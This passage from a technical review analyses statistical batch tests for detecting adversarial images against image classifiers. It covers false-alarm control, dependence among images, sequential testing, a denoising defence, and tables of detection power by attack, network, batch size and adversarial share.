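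PCD's power against PGD also fell from 0.344 to 0.175 when the budget rose from 1/255 to 2/255. Either of two effects could explain the fall. A larger budget lets the attack succeed on images that began further from the boundary, which would weaken any effect of selection. It also lets the attack push images further into the wrong category, where their features may be more stable.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found a related problem in two leading detectors for text classifiers. Both relied on common attacks stopping as soon as the label changes, which leaves most adversarial texts near a decision boundary. When they continued the attacks until the classifier was about as confident as it is on ordinary text, both detectors scored worse than random guessing on F1, which falls with missed attacks and false alarms.

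The same study gives some reason to think that a test like PCD could still work after this change. Yin and colleagues built a detector that masks words or randomly switches off parts of the network, then measures how the predictions vary. It kept more than 90% of its performance on the high-confidence attacks. So, at least in text, predictions can stay unstable under noise even after an attack has moved an input well past the boundary.

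Selection should matter less at larger budgets, because few images are excluded when an attack fools nearly all of them. It therefore explains VD's power of 1.000 against PGD at 3/255 and above less well than it explains the results at 1/255.

As a control, a tester could take the unaltered originals of the successful adversarial examples, which are clean borderline images, and compare batches of them with a separate random sample of clean images. If the originals raised alarms about as often as the altered versions, the selection of images would explain the detection. If they raised alarms about 5% of the time, the attack would be responsible. The experiment would also show whether an ordinary batch of ambiguous photographs can set off the test.

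## Controlling false alarms and responding to a flagged batch

Batch tests stay close to their stated false-alarm rate when a clean batch comes from the same collection as the reference set. At α = 0.05, Zhou and colleagues measured rates between 3.0% and 6.0% across seven tests. In deployment, however, images may depend on one another or change for harmless reasons, and the operator may run the test a hundred times a day.

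### Dependence between adversarial images

Gao and colleagues suspected that adversarial images are not independent. An attacker may make several from one original, or may attack the classifier's training images, which makes the resulting adversarial images dependent through the classifier's weights. They measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel score whose true value is zero only when two variables are independent.

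One adversarial collection came from running FGSM on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the other from using Square to make four altered versions of each test image. For each collection, the HSIC was computed between two separate subsets of 500 images and averaged over 100 draws. Both collections scored about 2% higher than clean images at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 13% to 14% higher at 20/255.

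The group attributes the rise to dependence, but greater spread among the images could also explain it. Their estimate includes each image's similarity to itself, so for independent images it averages about V₁V₂/n instead of zero. V₁ and V₂ are the kernel variances of the two subsets, the same quantity that VD compares, and n is 500. With a wide bandwidth, the variance grows in proportion to the average squared distance between images. If the kernel compares CIFAR-10 pixels, changing every value by 20/255 in unrelated directions adds about 10% to this average, so the score could rise by up to 20% without any dependence. The comparison also pairs images from the two subsets at random, so two versions of the same original are almost never paired.

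### The wild bootstrap

To allow for dependence, Gao and colleagues set SAMMD's threshold with the wild bootstrap. This method leaves every image in its own group and gives it a random weight. The weights follow the sequence

W_t = e^(−1/l) W_{t−1} + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) z_t,

where W₀ and all the z_t are independent standard normal variables. Each sample has its own sequence, and the tester subtracts the sequence's average from every weight in it. If aᵢ are the resulting weights for the reference images and bⱼ those for the query images, the resampled statistic is

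(1/n²) Σ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ bᵢbⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ aᵢbⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Repeating this with fresh weights gives a list of values to use in place of those from shuffling. The sums include each image's similarity to itself, so the observed statistic must include it too. The paper's pseudocode has a different formula, in which every term combines one weight from each sequence. The group's large-sample result covers the version above, so that is the one to implement.

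The constant l sets the range of dependence the test can account for. Weights s positions apart have a correlation of e^(−s/l), which for l = 20 is 0.95 between neighbours and 0.37 between images 20 places apart. Because neighbouring images get similar weights, the resampled values vary about as much as the real statistic even when neighbouring images resemble each other. This works only if dependent images are near each other in the sequence. The false-alarm guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas the permutation test's guarantee is exact at any sample size.

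Gao and colleagues tried eight values of l from 0.1 to 20 and kept 0.2, which gave the false-alarm rate closest to 5% on clean images. At that value, neighbouring weights have a correlation of e⁻⁵, or 0.007, which makes them practically independent. The version Gao and colleagues ran could therefore hardly correct for dependence. Its false-alarm rates on clean data were still near 5%, at 5.3% on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet.

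### Whose dependence matters

Dependence among adversarial images cannot raise the false-alarm rate, because a false alarm is an alarm on a clean batch. Gao and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the batch consists of independent clean images, so adversarial images appear only in batches that the test should flag.

The group's evidence for excess false alarms came from comparing two sets of adversarial images, where an ordinary permutation test rejected too often and the wild bootstrap brought the rate back to about 5%. That result would matter for testing whether two sets of adversarial images share a source, but a defender compares the batch with clean images. Zhou and colleagues use ordinary permutation for USAD.

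Dependence among clean images can cause false alarms. Suppose a camera supplies 48 clean frames, four nearly identical ones from each of 12 scenes, and that similarity averages 0.5 between unrelated images and is 1 between near-copies. Each frame has three near-copies among the other 47, which raises the average similarity within the batch to 0.53. The unbiased squared MMD then averages 0.03 instead of zero. Shuffling spreads the near-copies across both groups, so the shuffled values don't rise to match and the test flags clean batches too often.

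The same effect can inflate the test's measured power. If a batch contains several versions of each original image, the test may respond to the duplication as well as the attack. This should have mattered little in Gao and colleagues' experiments with the Square attack, because only about ten of the nearly 125,000 pairs in a random subset of 500 images come from the same original.

An operator who monitors video can space the frames further apart until they are nearly independent. The operator can also shuffle whole clips instead of frames, using a reference set of similar clips. The permutation proof then applies to the clips, but the 48 frames count as only 12 observations. If the footage has no natural breaks, the operator can use the wild bootstrap with a large l, as long as the sample is many times longer than l.

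### Harmless changes in the data

Independent clean images can still differ from the reference set. Zhou and colleagues studied this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of about 2,000 photographs built to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, drew 30 reference sets of 100 images, and tested each against 100 batches of 50 images. For comparison, they tested batches of PGD examples with a budget of 4/255.

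| Statistic | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged at α = 0.05 | PGD batches flagged at α = 0.05 | PGD batches flagged when 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches are |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |
| VD | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |

The excess false alarms come from a very mild change, since CIFAR-10.1 was meant to introduce no change. A new camera, different weather or an unusual mix of categories could have a much larger effect. Larger batches make false alarms more likely because they also increase the test's power to detect harmless differences. A firm that vets thousands of purchased pictures should therefore expect an ordinary test for equal distributions to reject batches from honest suppliers.

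The results in the last column of the table are encouraging, but they come from an easy case, since every image in the PGD batches was adversarial and VD detects this attack reliably even with ten images. A stricter threshold would reduce power more against a weaker attack or a mostly clean batch. The group also set the 1% threshold using CIFAR-10.1, so the result doesn't show how often the same threshold would flag a different harmless change.

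An operator can apply the same approach to past traffic they trust. They keep the reference set fixed, compute the statistic for many clean batches from the deployed system, and flag a new batch only if its value ranks among the highest. As with the permutation p-value, if the new batch comes from the same source as B earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any rank among all B + 1. A 1% level therefore needs at least 99 earlier batches, or 4,950 separate images in batches of 50. CIFAR-10.1 is too small for that, so Zhou and colleagues' batches must have shared images.

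### Testing for "close enough" instead of "equal"

Closeness testing builds the tolerance into the null hypothesis. The tester chooses a distance d between distributions and a tolerance d₀, and tests

d(P, Q) ≤ d₀ against d(P, Q) > d₀.

A permutation test cannot supply the threshold. Shuffling simulates the case where P and Q are equal, but the new null hypothesis allows them to differ up to the tolerance, so the images in the two groups are not exchangeable. The test statistics computed after shuffling would be too small, which would set the threshold too low and cause the test to reject batches that are within the tolerance.

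*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* develops a kernel version using norm-adaptive MMD, or NAMMD. For a Gaussian kernel it is

NAMMD = MMD² / (2 + V_P + V_Q),

where V_P and V_Q are again the kernel variances. The value always lies between 0 and 1. The denominator is there because the same MMD can be easier or harder to detect depending on how tightly the two distributions cluster. In the paper's simulation, pairs with the same squared MMD of 0.005 tended to give lower p-values when the distributions were more concentrated. With a squared MMD of 0.10, NAMMD is 0.042 if both variances are 0.2 and 0.028 if both are 0.8.

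For two samples of m images each, the test rejects when the estimated NAMMD exceeds

d₀ + z σ̂/√m,

where z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The estimate σ̂ is the standard deviation σ₁ from the kernel-tuning criterion, divided by the denominator of NAMMD. If d₀ = 0.01 and σ̂ = 0.067, the threshold is 0.026 with 50 images per sample and 0.013 with 1,500. The false-alarm guarantee holds only for large samples. It also relies on a normal approximation that breaks down as the true distance approaches zero, so a very small tolerance combined with a small batch is risky.

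Choosing the tolerance, d₀, is the hard part. The paper recommends finding a pair of datasets whose difference is acceptable, estimating the NAMMD between them from plenty of data, and using the result as d₀. Without such a pair, the tester can add increasing amounts of random noise to clean images and take the largest amount that seems negligible.

In one experiment, *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a re-collected version. It divided the 1,000 categories into ten groups, ordered by how much a classifier's average confidence differed between the two collections, and set the tolerance from the fourth group. With 150 images per sample, the test rejected about 5% of the time or less for groups whose confidence difference was no larger than the fourth group's, and more often for the rest. This suggests that the method can separate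 acceptable from unacceptable changes in real photographs.

Another experiment applied PGD to CIFAR-10 with budgets from 1/255 to 10/255 and used the distance at 4/255 as the tolerance. With 1,500 images per sample, the NAMMD test distinguished larger budgets from smaller ones better than a plain MMD test did. A defence should instead base its tolerance on the distances that harmless changes produce, because the tolerance in this experiment would accept any attack up to 4/255.

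A diluted attack can still fall within the tolerance. The squared MMD falls with the square of the adversarial share, so an attack with a NAMMD of 0.05 when every image is adversarial has a NAMMD of only about 0.002 when one image in five is. A tolerance of 0.01 would let it through no matter how many images the tester collected. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending VD and PCD to closeness testing, but leave a formal procedure to future work. Both methods still assume independent images, so they do not solve the problem of video frames.

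### Repeated testing

Testing 100 clean batches a day at α = 0.05 produces five false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of a day without any would be 0.6%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level α by the number of tests. Running each of the 100 tests at α = 0.0005 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a day at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The permutation test then needs at least 1,999 shuffles, which still takes little compute for batches of 50. The main drawback is lower power. According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the smallest detectable difference in VD's variances or PCD's embeddings grows roughly with √(log(1/α)/N), where N is the effective sample size. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes that difference about 1.6 times as large, and offsetting this takes about 2.5 times the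 effective sample size.

An operator who uses a sliding window and tests after every new image, instead of every fiftieth, runs nearly 5,000 tests a day on 5,000 images. Bonferroni correction then requires α = 0.00001 and at least 99,999 shuffles per test. This threshold is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring windows share almost all their images and usually give the same result.

Using one reference set for every test can push the false alarm rate above or below its intended level, because the permutation guarantee averages over the random choice of both reference and query images. A set of 100 might by chance be slightly unrepresentative, and an operator who keeps it could see ten false alarms a day while another sees two. Drawing a new reference set for each test from a large clean pool evens out these differences. Requiring a second alarm on the next batch also helps, but only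 if that test uses different reference images, since the same unrepresentative set can otherwise cause both alarms.

Sequential tests avoid fixing the batch size in advance. They update the evidence after every image and control the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they run. A kernel version works like a series of fair bets. The tester starts with a capital of C₀ = 1 and, for each new query image y_t, draws a fresh reference image x_t. Let f_t(u) be half the difference between u's average similarity to the earlier reference images and its average similarity to the earlier query images. The capital then becomes

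C_t = C_{t−1} (1 + λ[f_t(x_t) − f_t(y_t)]),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the capital at stake.

While the queries are clean, x_t and y_t come from the same distribution, so the bracket averages zero and the tester cannot profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the tester raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20. If the queries are adversarial, the bracket's average approaches half the squared MMD and the capital tends to grow. With an average gain of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and λ = 0.5, it would reach 20 after roughly 70 images.

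A long clean period can reduce the capital, which delays detection once an attack begins. Resetting the capital to 1 every morning limits this delay and still allows at most one false alarm every 20 days on average, compared with five a day. The test requires a fresh reference image for every query, because reusing old ones would make the bets unfair. It also checks for exact equality, so a small harmless change will eventually trigger it. Gao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested only batches of fixed size, so their power figures don't apply to sequential tests.

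### Finding the adversarial images in a flagged batch

After an alarm, the operator can slow traffic from the source while looking for the images responsible. Zhou and colleagues show how to split their statistics into one contribution per query image. For VD, let

vⱼ = 1/m − [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ),

which is image j's share of the batch's variance. Its contribution to VD is

[V̂(X) − V̂(Y)] × [V̂(X)/m − vⱼ],

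and the contributions of all m images add up to VD exactly.

In the earlier example with X = {0, 0.2, 0.4} and Y = {−0.6, 0.2, 1.0}, the two outer points of Y contribute 0.114 each and the middle one 0.073. The middle point lies at the centre of the reference group, yet it accounts for almost a quarter of the total. A high rank therefore means that an image is far from the rest of the batch, as a clean image from a rare category may also be. If the batch is too tightly clustered rather than too spread out, the ranking reverses and images near the centre come first.

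For PCD, an image contributes more when its covariance matrix resembles others in the batch and differs from those in the reference set. This favours groups of adversarial images that react to noise in the same way, so a lone adversarial image may rank low. USAD combines the two contributions using the same weights it uses for the statistics. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the ranking to decide which images to examine first, but give no guarantee for individual images.

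An operator should not delete the highest-ranked images and retest the remainder until the alarm stops. The remaining images are no longer a random sample, so the p-value is invalid, and almost any batch would pass after enough deletions.

A single-image detector can search the flagged batch instead. In the earlier example of 1,000 queries with ten adversarial images, running a detector on every query flagged about 50 clean images. If all ten adversarial images fall in the same batch of 50 and the detector runs only on flagged batches, it would flag about two clean images in that batch. The batch test also flags one clean batch on average, in which the detector would flag another two or three images.

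The saving depends on the batch test catching the attack. When one image in five was adversarial, VD missed about a fifth of the PGD batches at 4/255, and the detector would never run on those batches. If the attacker spread the ten images across ten different batches, the batch test would be almost useless.

### Cleaning the images

Discarding a flagged batch also throws away its clean images, which is a problem where data are scarce, as with medical scans of rare diseases. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed repairing the images instead. *DDAD* is an earlier version of *One Stone, Two Birds*, which shortens the method's name to DAD.

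The method uses MMD both to train a denoiser and to detect adversarial batches. Training first tunes SAMMD's kernel on clean and adversarial images, then freezes it. A denoising network then learns to alter adversarial images, with some random noise added, to reduce the MMD between the repaired images and clean ones plus 0.01 times the classifier's error on the repaired images. In use, the system computes the MMD between each incoming batch and a clean reference batch. If the value is below a threshold, the images go straight to the classifier. Otherwise, the whole batch passes through the denoiser first.

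The motivation is a theorem that, in two-category problems, a classifier's error rate on adversarial images is at most its error rate on clean images plus the L¹ divergence between the two distributions, so bringing the distributions closer together should limit the error rate on adversarial images. The theorem supports the method less strongly than it seems to, because the L¹ divergence can be as high as 2, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. In addition, the denoiser reduces MMD, which can be small even when the L¹ divergence is large.

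Zhang and colleagues compared *DDAD* with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and with purification, which cleans every image using a generative model. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first for clean images and then for attacked ones. For each rival approach, it shows the method with the highest accuracy under attack. The attacks on *DDAD* targeted the whole defence, including the detector and the denoiser.

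| Dataset, network and budget | *DDAD* | Adversarial training | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28, 8/255 | 94.16 / 67.53 | 87.51 / 63.38 | 90.16 / 55.82 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70, 8/255 | 93.91 / 67.68 | 92.22 / 66.56 | 90.53 / 56.88 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 78.61 / 53.85 | 64.02 / 34.96 | 70.74 / 42.15 |

*DDAD*'s lead is large on ImageNet-1K but only about one percentage point under attack on CIFAR-10 with the larger network, where the best competing method was trained on extra data. The comparison also favours *DDAD* because it processed batches of 100 images that were either all clean or all adversarial, while the competing methods treat each image separately and gain nothing from this sorting.

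On mixed batches from CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80% as the adversarial share rose to around 30%, and then declined gradually to about 70%. At low shares the detector tends to classify the batch as clean, so the adversarial images reach the classifier unrepaired. Zhang and colleagues report that the method still outperformed competing methods on mixed batches.

Zhang and colleagues chose fixed thresholds for the detector from validation results, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet-1K, instead of using a permutation test, so its false-alarm rate has no formal guarantee. A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that discards images, because every image still receives a label, though the denoiser may make that label less accurate.

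## Detection power by attack, dataset, network and batch

The chance that a batch test detects an attack depends on the attack, its perturbation budget, the network that supplies the features, the batch size and the share of adversarial images in the batch. Gao et al. and Zhou et al. varied all five, with attackers who did not know about the test. In the results below, the features come from the attacked network and the significance level α is 0.05.

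### The 2021 results

Gao and colleagues worked mainly with batches of 500 images and perturbation budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. They attacked ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet. SAMMD had more power than six existing two-sample tests on all three datasets, and attacks on SVHN were easier to detect than attacks on CIFAR-10. They reported power only in graphs, so there are no exact figures to compare with later results.

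Detection is fairly easy at those budgets. When Zhou and colleagues ran SAMMD on a ResNet-18 with only 50 CIFAR-10 images per batch, its power at 6/255 was already between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the attack. The 2021 results support using the test to vet large datasets against attacks with large budgets. They are much weaker evidence for using it in monitoring, which needs small batches and may face weaker attacks.

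### Batches of 50 adversarial images

Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 50 adversarial images at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Each pair of numbers below gives the power of SAMMD first and USAD second. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

| Network and dataset | Attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
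| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.160 / 0.298 | 0.554 / 1.000 | 0.986 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| | BIM | 0.148 / 0.219 | 0.250 / 0.985 | 0.792 / 1.000 | 0.980 / 1.000 |
| | CW | 0.147 / 0.528 | 0.139 / 0.850 | 0.478 / 1.000 | 0.948 / 1.000 |
| | FGSM | 0.190 / 0.810 | 0.226 / 0.842 | 0.682 / 0.987 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| | PGD | 0.192 / 0.663 | 0.200 / 0.925 | 0.832 / 1.000 | 0.986 / 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | AutoAttack | 0.107 / 0.748 | 0.310 / 0.998 | 0.953 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
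| | BIM | 0.102 / 0.196 | 0.158 / 0.634 | 0.467 / 0.989 | 0.970 / 1.000 |
| | CW | 0.055 / 0.640 | 0.094 / 0.980 | 0.491 / 1.000 | 0.952 / 1.000 |
| | FGSM | 0.051 / 0.135 | 0.075 / 0.312 | 0.402 / 0.966 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| | PGD | 0.090 / 0.217 | 0.169 / 0.813 | 0.450 / 0.994 | 0.975 / 1.000 |
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet-1K | AutoAttack | 0.691 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| | BIM | 0.758 / 1.000 | 0.846 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
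| | CW | 0.472 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| | FGSM | 0.732 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| | PGD | 0.545 / 1.000 | 0.606 / 1.000 | 0.949 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the choice of test hardly matters, because even SAMMD flags about 95% of batches or more. At 4/255, USAD still flags at least 96% of batches, but SAMMD misses more than half of the CW batches on ResNet-18 and, on ResNet-50, more than half of the batches from every attack except AutoAttack. At 1/255, SAMMD's power on ResNet-50 is between 0.05 and 0.11, so it flags attacked batches only slightly more often than clean ones. USAD is also unreliable at 1/255, except on the vision transformer.

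The hardest attack to detect depends on the network, the test and the perturbation budget. On ResNet-18, the hardest for USAD is BIM at 1/255, while FGSM and CW are about tied for hardest at 2/255. SAMMD does worst against CW at all four budgets on that network, although BIM is almost as hard at 1/255. On ResNet-50, FGSM is the hardest for both tests at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.

FGSM at 1/255 is the easiest attack for USAD to detect on ResNet-18 (0.810) and the hardest on ResNet-50 (0.135). This reversal may be partly because the tests use only images on which the attack succeeds. ResNet-18 has only ten categories to distinguish, so a single step of 1/255 probably fools it only on unusually ambiguous pictures. Many of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 categories are similar, so the same step may fool ResNet-50 on many ordinary pictures.

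AutoAttack, a standard benchmark for how well a classifier withstands attacks, is a poor choice as the only benchmark for a batch test. On both ResNets, it was the easiest attack for SAMMD to detect at 2/255 and 4/255. On ResNet-50 at 4/255, SAMMD's power was 0.95 against AutoAttack but below 0.50 against the other four attacks. An attack that is very good at fooling the classifier probably moves the features further than it needs to, which makes the batch easier to distinguish from clean images.

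The ResNet-50 results also support combining VD and PCD more strongly than the ResNet-18 ablations did, because each component was weak against an attack that the other detected better. Against PGD at 2/255, VD had a power of 0.335, PCD 0.755 and USAD 0.813. Against CW at 1/255, VD had a power of 0.596, PCD 0.206 and USAD 0.640.

### How the networks differ

Detection power can depend as much on the network as on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 2/255, SAMMD's power averaged over the five attacks was 0.27 on ResNet-18, 0.16 on ResNet-50 and 0.89 on ViT-B-16. The two ResNets were tested on different datasets, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the network from that of the dataset. ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 both classified ImageNet-1K images, so the gap between them is more likely due to the network, or to how the attacks act on it.

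USAD's perfect detection on ViT-B-16 comes from PCD, which flagged every batch from every attack even at 1/255. VD did much worse, with power of 0.593 against BIM and 0.495 against PGD, although the paper's text describes it as perfect against both. Against FGSM, VD's power rose from 0.533 at 1/255 to 0.811 at 3/255, then fell to 0.643 at 8/255.

A larger budget can lower VD's power if the attack shifts the features far but leaves their spread close to that of clean features. SAMMD's results fit this explanation, because MMD responds to such a shift and SAMMD flagged every FGSM batch at budgets of 2/255 and above. The older MMD statistic clearly beats VD here on the same features, which weakens the general claim that attacks mainly change the spread.

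The ViT-B-16 figures have less support than the ResNet figures because Zhou and colleagues published false-alarm checks for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, but not for ViT-B-16. A perfect score at the smallest budget could reflect a real weakness of these attacks or an accidental difference in how the clean and adversarial images were prepared. Testing clean batches processed in the same two ways against each other would reveal such a difference.

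On CIFAR-10, the group also attacked two wide ResNets with perturbations of 4/255. On WRN-28, USAD's power ranged from 0.860 against BIM to 1.000 against AutoAttack and FGSM, while SAMMD's ranged from 0.287 to 0.748. On WRN-70, the ranges were 0.956 to 1.000 for USAD and 0.416 to 0.943 for SAMMD. BIM was the hardest attack to detect for both tests on both networks. The paper's summary that USAD detects all attacks almost perfectly from 4/255 upwards holds for the networks in the table but not for WRN-28.

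VD was especially erratic on WRN-28. Its power was 0.484 against CW and 0.321 against PGD, compared with 0.910 and 0.937 for PCD. In the transfer experiments, however, VD detected nearly all the images made to attack WRN-28 when ResNet-18 supplied the features. The attacked network is evidently not always the best source of features for a given statistic.

The margins quoted for those two VD results are also unusually wide, at about 0.10. Zhou and colleagues averaged over ten trials of 100 tests each. If the power were 0.40 in every trial, chance would make individual trials vary by only about 0.05 and their average by about 0.015. Something else must have varied between trials, possibly the reference set.

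The multi-kernel MMD tests did well against some attacks on WRN-28 but not others. MMD-DUAL had a power of 0.938 against CW, slightly below USAD's 0.953, but only 0.523 against BIM, where USAD had 0.860. MMD-FUSE had a power of 0.789 against BIM, higher than either VD or PCD alone, but 0.748 against PGD, where USAD had 0.959.

### Attacks limited by other norms

An L2 budget limits the overall size of the change to an image, so an attack can still change a few pixel values by a large amount. Zhou and colleagues tested L2 budgets from 48/255 to 104/255 on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. USAD flagged almost every AutoAttack and FGSM batch at 48/255, and almost every batch from all four tested attacks at 64/255 and above. SAMMD approached the same power only at considerably larger budgets.

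These L2 attacks were easier to detect than L∞ attacks of similar L2 length. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 produces a change of L2 length 55/255, compared with 48/255 for the L2 attacks. But USAD caught only 30% of AutoAttack batches under the L∞ budget of 1/255. An L2 attack can concentrate its change on the pixels that most influence the classifier, which probably moves the features further for the same length.

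An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to an image's pixel values. With values between 0 and 1, a budget of 10 would allow a change of about 0.8/255 to every value, or a change from 0 to 1 in ten of them. At this budget, VD had a power of 0.977 and PCD had 0.231. PCD's power rose to 0.719 at a budget of 30. USAD stayed close to VD and flagged nearly every batch.

An L0 budget limits only the number of pixels that change. Zhou and colleagues let the Sparse-PGD attack change 10 to 100 of the 1,024 pixels by any amount, and both VD and USAD caught nearly all the batches. They did not run SAMMD or the other MMD tests against the L0 and L1 attacks, so it is unclear whether detecting these attacks requires the newer statistics.

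The same group tested its method on 65 video clips from two categories of UCF101, a collection of human actions. For each attacked clip, the group compared 40 clean frames with 40 adversarial ones. The method detected 53 of the 65 attacks, or 81.5%, and raised no false alarms.

The video result needs more caution than the image results. Frames of one clip resemble one another, so the permutation guarantee does not apply. The absence of false alarms is also a little suspicious, because 65 independent clean comparisons at a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce no alarms only about 4% of the time. The clean groups may have been more alike than two separate samples would be, for instance because their frames came from the same video.

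### Batch size

To measure the effect of batch size, Zhou and colleagues used PGD at 4/255 on ResNet-18, again with wholly adversarial batches.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 40 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
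| PCD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A better test statistic can detect attacks with far fewer images. MMD-DUAL detected more attacks with 20 images than SAMMD did with 50, and VD detected all of them with 10. For a monitor that receives one query a minute, VD would raise an alarm after 10 minutes, while SAMMD would have a good chance of raising one after 50.

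Ten images may not be enough for USAD in other settings, despite its perfect scores here. This attack was so easy for VD that the experiment doesn't show the batch size at which USAD starts to fail. On WRN-28, USAD missed 14% of BIM batches at the same budget even with 50 images, and it would presumably miss more with ten. A tester should measure power at the intended batch size against attacks that the test sometimes misses, because perfect scores don't show how close the test is to failing.

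### Adversarial share

Real batches may contain mostly clean images, so the next results are for batches in which the share of adversarial images falls from 100% to 20%. The attack and network are the same, and each batch has 50 images.

| Test | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.806 | 0.274 | 0.068 |
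| PCD | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 |

Most of the tests lose their power somewhere between 80% and 40%. VD holds out much longer, and the formula for the variance of a mixture suggests why. With an adversarial share η, the batch's variance differs from the clean variance by

η [V_A − V_P + (1 − η) MMD²(P, A)].

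The factor η outside the brackets shrinks as the attack is diluted. If adversarial features are more widely spread than clean ones, the expression inside the brackets is positive and grows as η shrinks, so VD's signal falls more slowly than the share of adversarial images. MMD and PCD have no growing term to offset the dilution.

Zhou and colleagues then tested batches with lower shares of adversarial images, using PGD at the larger budget of 8/255 and a reference set of 100 images. The table gives USAD's power.

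| Adversarial share | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| 1% | no adversarial images | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.067 |

At 10%, USAD is mediocre on smaller batches and good on larger ones. At 5%, it misses three in five batches even when they contain 1,000 images. At 1% and 2%, it flags between 5% and 11% of batches, which is of little practical use because it also flags about 5% of clean ones.

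The MMD tests did worse. When 10% of the images were adversarial, MMD-DUAL's power rose from 0.189 with 50 images to 0.578 with 1,000. SAMMD, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE never got above 0.072, even with 100 adversarial images in the largest batches. The comparison didn't include VD, which might have done better than USAD here too, as it did when 20% were adversarial.

USAD's detection rate depends more on the share of adversarial images in a batch than on their number. At 8/255, USAD detected every batch of 50 adversarial images, but only 40% of batches that mixed 50 adversarial images with 950 clean ones. At 4/255, it detected every batch of 10 adversarial images, but only 35% of batches that mixed 10 adversarial images with 40 clean ones.

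The best batch size for a monitor depends on how the attack arrives. If an attacker sends ten adversarial images in a row, a window of ten can contain only those images, while a window of 50 would mix them with 40 clean ones. If the attacker spreads them evenly through the traffic, they make up the same low share of small and large windows, so a larger window helps only by giving the test more samples. To cover both cases, an operator can run two window sizes, with a stricter significance level for each to account for the extra tests.

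### The sample-size rule

Zhou and colleagues derive a rule for how much more data a test needs when a smaller share of the batch is adversarial. Let Δ be the size of the difference a statistic measures between clean and adversarial images. For VD, Δ is the size of the expression in brackets above. For PCD, it is the distance between the mean embeddings of the two sets of covariance matrices. If a share η of a batch is adversarial, the batch differs from the reference distribution by ηΔ.

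Chance variation in the estimate of that difference is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the effective sample size nm/(n + m). The ratio of signal to noise is proportional to √N ηΔ. Up to a constant C that depends on the kernel, the rule for missing at most a fraction β of attacked batches is

N η² Δ² ≥ C [log(1/α) + log(1/β)].

Because η is squared, halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size. Halving Δ, for example by using a less visible attack, has the same effect. Stricter error rates need comparatively little extra data because they enter the formula through logarithms. At α = 0.05, reducing missed batches from 20% to 5% requires an effective sample size about 30% larger, according to the formula.

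Because the constant is unknown, a tester can use the rule only to extrapolate batch sizes from a measured result, as long as Δ stays about the same. For VD, Δ changes with the share, so the extrapolation is rougher.

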